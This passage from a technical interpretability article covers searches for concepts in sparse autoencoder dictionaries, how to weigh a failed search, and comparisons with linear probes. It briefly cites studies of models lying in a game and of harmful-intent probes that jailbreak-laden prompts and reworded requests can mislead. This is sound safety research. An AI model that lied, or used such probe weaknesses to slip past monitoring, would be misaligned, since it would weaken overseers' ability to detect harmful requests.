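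All four models' activations clearly distinguished famous athletes from invented ones, but the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for only 19. Under more lenient grading, the numbers were 6 and 33. A search that contrasted famous with invented names could therefore find a latent that tracks how familiar a name is, which researchers could mistake for one that tracks whether the model can answer the question.

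Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known only if the model answered questions about it correctly, which guards against the simplest form of this mistake. But the names a model can answer questions about are mostly common ones. Varying knowledge and name frequency independently would require common names the model gets wrong and rare names it gets right. Brzezinka's results for the smallest model show that the first kind is easy to find, but finding the second would probably take a much larger search.

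### Three pools of answers

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used two contrasts at once to find latents behind a habit of Qwen3-1.7B. When they asked the model introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, it kept returning to a small philosophical vocabulary. They collected 100 answers to each of 20 introspective questions and 20 practical ones, about things like recipes and car repairs, and sorted the answers into three pools:

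- Pool A has 1,633 introspective answers that contain at least one of eight nouns, including "consciousness", "existence" and "meaning".
- Pool B has 367 introspective answers that contain none of them.
- Pool C has 1,994 practical answers.

The search averaged each latent's activation over the tokens of each answer, standardised the differences A − B and A − C across the dictionary, and shortlisted the 50 latents with the highest average of the two. Comparing A with B keeps the kind of question the same, and comparing A with C adds a strong contrast in case the one between A and B is too weak.

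The split between A and B is a split by vocabulary, so a difference in wording is part of the design. The pools are three of the four groups in a crossed design, with the introspective question as one factor and the eight nouns as the other. The missing group is practical answers that contain the nouns, of which there were only six, and the researchers dropped them. Suppose a latent responds with strength $\alpha$ to an introspective answer and $\beta$ to the nouns, and gains a further $\gamma$ when both are present. Before standardisation, its score is

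$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\beta+\gamma) + (\alpha+\beta+\gamma)\big] = \tfrac{\alpha}{2} + \beta + \gamma$$

The activation difference counts the full strength of a latent for the nouns but only half the strength of a latent for introspection. The resulting ranking suits a study of why the model overuses certain words, but it would favor the wrong latents for someone looking for introspection itself.

Averaging the contrasts also lets one dominate. A latent with standardised differences of 0 and 40 outranks one with 15 and 15, though only the second distinguishes A from both other pools. Taking the minimum instead, as Ferrando and colleagues do, would reverse that order.

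The 500 bootstrap samples and 200 permutations described earlier all reuse these pools, so they can't show whether the sorting itself created a difference. The researchers also used some judgment in choosing the nouns. Ten met their criteria, and they left out "nature" and "universe" as too general. Including those two would have moved 142 answers from pool B to pool A. Pool B had only 47 answers for Gemma 2 2B, so the A − B contrast is much less certain for that model.

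They then tested some of the latents by steering at several strengths, and found that testing at only one strength can lead to the wrong label. Judging by the texts that activated it most, one Gemma latent seemed to be for disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 97% of the model's answers to three introspective questions contained such a disclaimer. Steering moderately against the latent reduced this to 61%, as expected from the label, but the model also spoke as "we" in every answer, up from 6%. The text was about as varied as normal, so the output had not broken down.

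Either strengthening or weakening a similar latent in Qwen reduced disclaimers, and contemplative musings often replaced them. This result is less clear because most of the steered text at the relevant strength was repetitive. The researchers screened all 50 shortlisted Qwen latents and found no other convincing case, partly because strong steering made the model repeat itself so often.

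## What an unsuccessful search shows about the dictionary

Even with careful prompts, a searcher may examine every latent on a shortlist and find none that seems to track the concept. The dictionary may lack such a latent, but there are four other possible explanations.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The target latent never fired on the prompts | Positive prompts with new wording, settings or token positions activate a promising latent that was at zero before |
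| It fired, but other latents outranked it | It appears further down the list, or near the top with another score or other negative prompts |
| It was on the shortlist, but the searcher didn't recognise it | It separates new prompts with the concept from new prompts without it, regardless of its label |
| Several latents share the concept | No single latent separates the new prompts, but a small group does, and each member fires on a different part of the concept |
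| The dictionary has no latent for it | All of these checks fail, although the same procedure reliably finds comparable latents |

The easiest check is to test the shortlisted latents on new prompts while ignoring their labels, because automatic labels are often misleading. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined the labels of the first 50 latents in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input text even though the latents seemed to relate to the model's next word. Two were wrong, and three were unclear or wordy. Standard label scores don't reveal all of these failures. For one latent that seems to anticipate words related to applications, a label describing only its inputs scored 85.5%, while one describing the words it anticipates scored 55%.

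Labels can also point to the wrong latents. In transcripts of a game in which models lied, *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that latents with labels such as "deception and manipulation" mostly did not fire. The only latent that fired reliably had a label about secrecy in interactions, which someone looking for deception might have skipped. Some latents have no label at all. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in a public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. They suggest that the rest may lack labels because Goodfire, which released the dictionary, removed many harmful features. A search for a harmful concept that relied on those labels could fail just because labels are missing.

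Ranking the latents again by a score that corrects for scale also takes little work. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) kept the raw difference in means because they selected 1,024 latents at a time, and earlier work had found that the correction helped only when selecting fewer than 32. A person reading latents one by one often stops at a few dozen, so the correction matters more there.

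A latent that never fired is harder to detect, because thousands of irrelevant latents also score zero. Feature absorption can keep it from firing, and so can prompts that fail to put the model in the relevant state. For example, a model that doesn't know the right answer isn't lying when it gives a wrong one. In their work on honesty, Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore kept only questions that the model had answered correctly when not pushed to lie.

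### How much a failed search should change the estimate

How strongly a failure suggests absence depends on the recall of the search. Let $p$ be the searcher's probability, before the search, that the dictionary has a target latent, and let $r$ be the recall. A search that finds nothing changes the probability to

$$P(\text{target exists} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

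The numerator is the probability that the latent exists and the search misses it. The second term in the denominator is the probability that it doesn't exist, in which case the search finds nothing unless the searcher accepts a wrong latent.

| Probability before the search (illustration) | After failure with recall 0.5 | Recall 0.9 | Recall 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
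| 70% | 54% | 19% | 2% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

Someone who gives a 70% chance that the latent exists, then fails to find it in a search with a recall of 0.5, should still think it more likely than not to exist. The search would need a recall of about 0.98 to bring the probability down to 5%.

A second search with a recall of 0.5 would lower the 54% to 37%, but only if its misses were independent of the first search's misses. Ranking the same activations by Cohen's d instead of the raw difference wouldn't meet this condition, because a latent that never fired on the prompts scores zero on both. New prompts, another pooling method or a search by attribution would come closer to independence.

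### Estimating recall from known latents

Recall depends on the whole procedure, including the prompts, the pooling, the score, the cutoff and the person who reads the results. A searcher can estimate it directly by searching for latents already known to exist. The searcher picks some latents with clear meanings, writes prompts for each concept in the same way as for the real target, and runs the same search with the same cutoff. The estimated recall is the share of these latents that the search finds.

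The known latents must come from a source other than an activation-difference search, because otherwise the test includes only latents that this kind of search can find. A better way is to draw latents at random from the dictionary, read the texts that activate them, and write a short description of each. A second person, who sees only the descriptions, then writes the prompts and runs the search. This still leaves out latents whose meaning nobody could work out, which are probably harder to find.

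A perfect result on a small test says less than it seems to. A search with recall $r$ finds all of 20 known latents with probability $r^{20}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$$

so 20 successes out of 20 support only a recall of about 0.86 or more at 95% confidence. With a single miss, the lower limit falls to about 0.78. Showing a recall of at least 0.9 takes 29 successes without a miss, and showing 0.99 takes 299.

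At a recall of 0.86, a failed search lowers the probability that the dictionary contains the latent from 70% to about 25%. This estimate is cautious because 0.86 is the lower limit, and the true recall is probably higher. If every recall from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the test, then after 20 successes the chance of missing the next comparable latent is 1 in 22, and a failed search lowers the probability from 70% to about 10%.

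These figures apply only if the test concepts resemble the target. Suppose a search has a recall of 0.95 for concrete things such as bridges and animals but only 0.4 for abstract concepts such as deception. It would find all 20 of 20 concrete test latents about 36% of the time. A searcher who then failed to find a deception latent and assumed a recall of 0.95 would lower the probability that one exists from 70% to 10%. With the correct recall of 0.4, the probability would fall only to 58%.

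Abstract concepts have no fixed vocabulary, so cue latents are more likely to outrank the target. Rare concepts have fewer examples in the text sample that people use to interpret latents, so their latents are likely to have vaguer labels.

Jiang and colleagues ran a related check on texts with known differences. They compared film descriptions from different genres and model-written answers in different tones, then ranked latents by the difference in how often they fired. GPT-5 judged how well the top five latents matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same concept, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones. These scores don't measure recall, because related latents get half credit and nobody had first confirmed that the dictionary contained a latent for each difference. Genre and tone are also common properties, so the result provides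 little evidence about searches for rare ones.

Synthetic data lets researchers know what a dictionary should contain. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activation vectors from 16,384 known directions and recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents on them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most common directions and uses the rest as negative controls. A searcher can imitate a negative control in a real dictionary by deleting a known latent from the ranking and repeating the search. If the searcher then accepts another latent in its place, the search is also likely to produce false finds when the dictionary lacks the target.

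### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered families of related concepts. They gave the model a short prompt that named one member, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the final token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each latent based on the texts that activated it, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. For example, an explanation that described mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

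*Scaling Monosemanticity* found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in its dictionary of 34 million latents, although the model could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them.

Part of the gap may come from the search, which used one prompt per concept and no negative prompts, and stopped after five latents. Latents for London, for local government or for the last word of a borough's name could have taken all five places. A borough's latent could also have received a vague explanation, such as "areas of east London", and failed the strict test. The researchers did not measure the search's recall. If it was 0.8, the dictionary covers 75% of the boroughs (0.6/0.8), and if it was 0.6, the dictionary covers all of them.

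However, they found good evidence that many of the latents their search missed really are absent from the dictionary. They ran the same kind of search for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They also counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Almost all the elements that appeared often had a latent, but those that rarely or never appeared did not.

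The frequency a concept needed in order to have a latent was similar across categories and fell as dictionaries grew. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they didn't fire on any of 10 million tokens. In the largest, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

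A weak search alone would not easily produce this pattern. The researchers searched all three dictionaries in the same way and found more of the rare concepts in the larger ones, even though a larger dictionary has more latents that could fill the top five places, which should make each target harder to find. Rarity could still lower the search's recall as well as the dictionary's coverage, for instance if latents for rare names fire more weakly. The 40% of boroughs without a recognised latent is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how many the dictionary lacks, though real absence probably accounts for much of it.

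Later work also links missing latents to the training data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) examined an SAE trained on bird images and found no dedicated latent for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* treats training data coverage as a separate source of failure, and warns that one SAE design may seem better than another only because its training data covered more.

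A searcher can therefore use a concept's frequency to set the starting probability that the dictionary has a latent for it. If a concept appears once in 100 million tokens and the dictionary has 12 million live latents, a starting probability of 70% is too high. If the same rule held for a much smaller dictionary, with 16,384 latents, a concept would have to appear about once in 16,000 tokens for an even chance of having a latent, although this extrapolates far beyond the sizes that Templeton and colleagues tested. The rule is also hard to apply to abstract concepts. A researcher can count how often "zirconium" appears, but most texts that involve deception never use the word.

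### Missing from the dictionary but present in the model

A model may represent a concept even if the dictionary has no latent for it. For example, the model could list all the London boroughs, though the dictionary didn't have a latent for every one. Several latents together may carry the information. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be identified by a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York State. The information may also be in the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or at another layer. Ma and colleagues add that a model could represent reasoning in a nonlinear way that no single direction captures.

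*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on synthetic activation vectors built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. Three common designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data, so the result depends on the design and may not carry over to language models. Still, it shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a particular latent exists.

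### Probes as a comparison

Linear probes can help to locate the missing information. The searcher trains one probe on the model's raw activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions, then compares both with the best single latent on new prompts. If only the raw-activation probe works, the SAE has probably lost the information. If both probes work but no single latent does, the information is probably spread over several latents. If both probes fail, the model may not represent the concept at that layer in a form that a linear probe can detect.

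Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison for harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some of their harmful training prompts had jailbreaks attached, and some of the harmless ones contained a harmful request along with an instruction that changed the task, such as counting the words in the request. The test prompts came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks and instructions.

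The probe on raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the test prompts. The best single latent was much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. Groups of five or more latents, chosen by difference in means or by regression, did nearly as well as the probe on familiar kinds of prompt but worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap, so the original dictionary probably lacked some latents specific to chat. A probe on the original SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.048 lower than the probe on raw activations on the test prompts, so the dictionary had kept most of the information, though no single latent isolated it.

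The researchers could not tell why. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts the model uses, or the SAE might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in discussing the results that even a perfect SAE might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. The objection also applies to failed searches, because people can train a probe for any category they can label, including one the model doesn't represent as a single concept. A dictionary that lacks a latent for such a category isn't defective.

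Confounds in the prompts also affect a probe. Smith and colleagues noticed early on that a latent for question marks separated their two sets of prompts well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format before the final comparison. Otherwise, the probe would presumably have learned these differences too, and its high score would have been weak evidence that it detected harmful intent.

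In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions or questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on similar prompts, but only 0% to 43% accurate on other collections of harmful requests. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests while keeping the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. After the researchers reworded the harmless requests, at most 17% were still misclassified in the cases they report. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful set. Smith and colleagues had put harmful wording on both sides of their training data, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

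Later probes are better but still respond partly to wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on prompts that use alarming words in both safe requests, such as killing a Python process, and unsafe ones, such as killing a person. On held-out types of prompt from the same collection, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text classifier's. On independent prompts the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also concludes that changes in the kind of prompt remain a difficult problem for probes.

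A probe's success where a search failed is evidence of a gap in the dictionary only if that success doesn't depend on cues. If the probe has learned to recognise question marks, the search may have been right to find no latent for harmful intent in the same data. Training and testing the probe on crossed prompts makes it less likely that its success depends on such cues.
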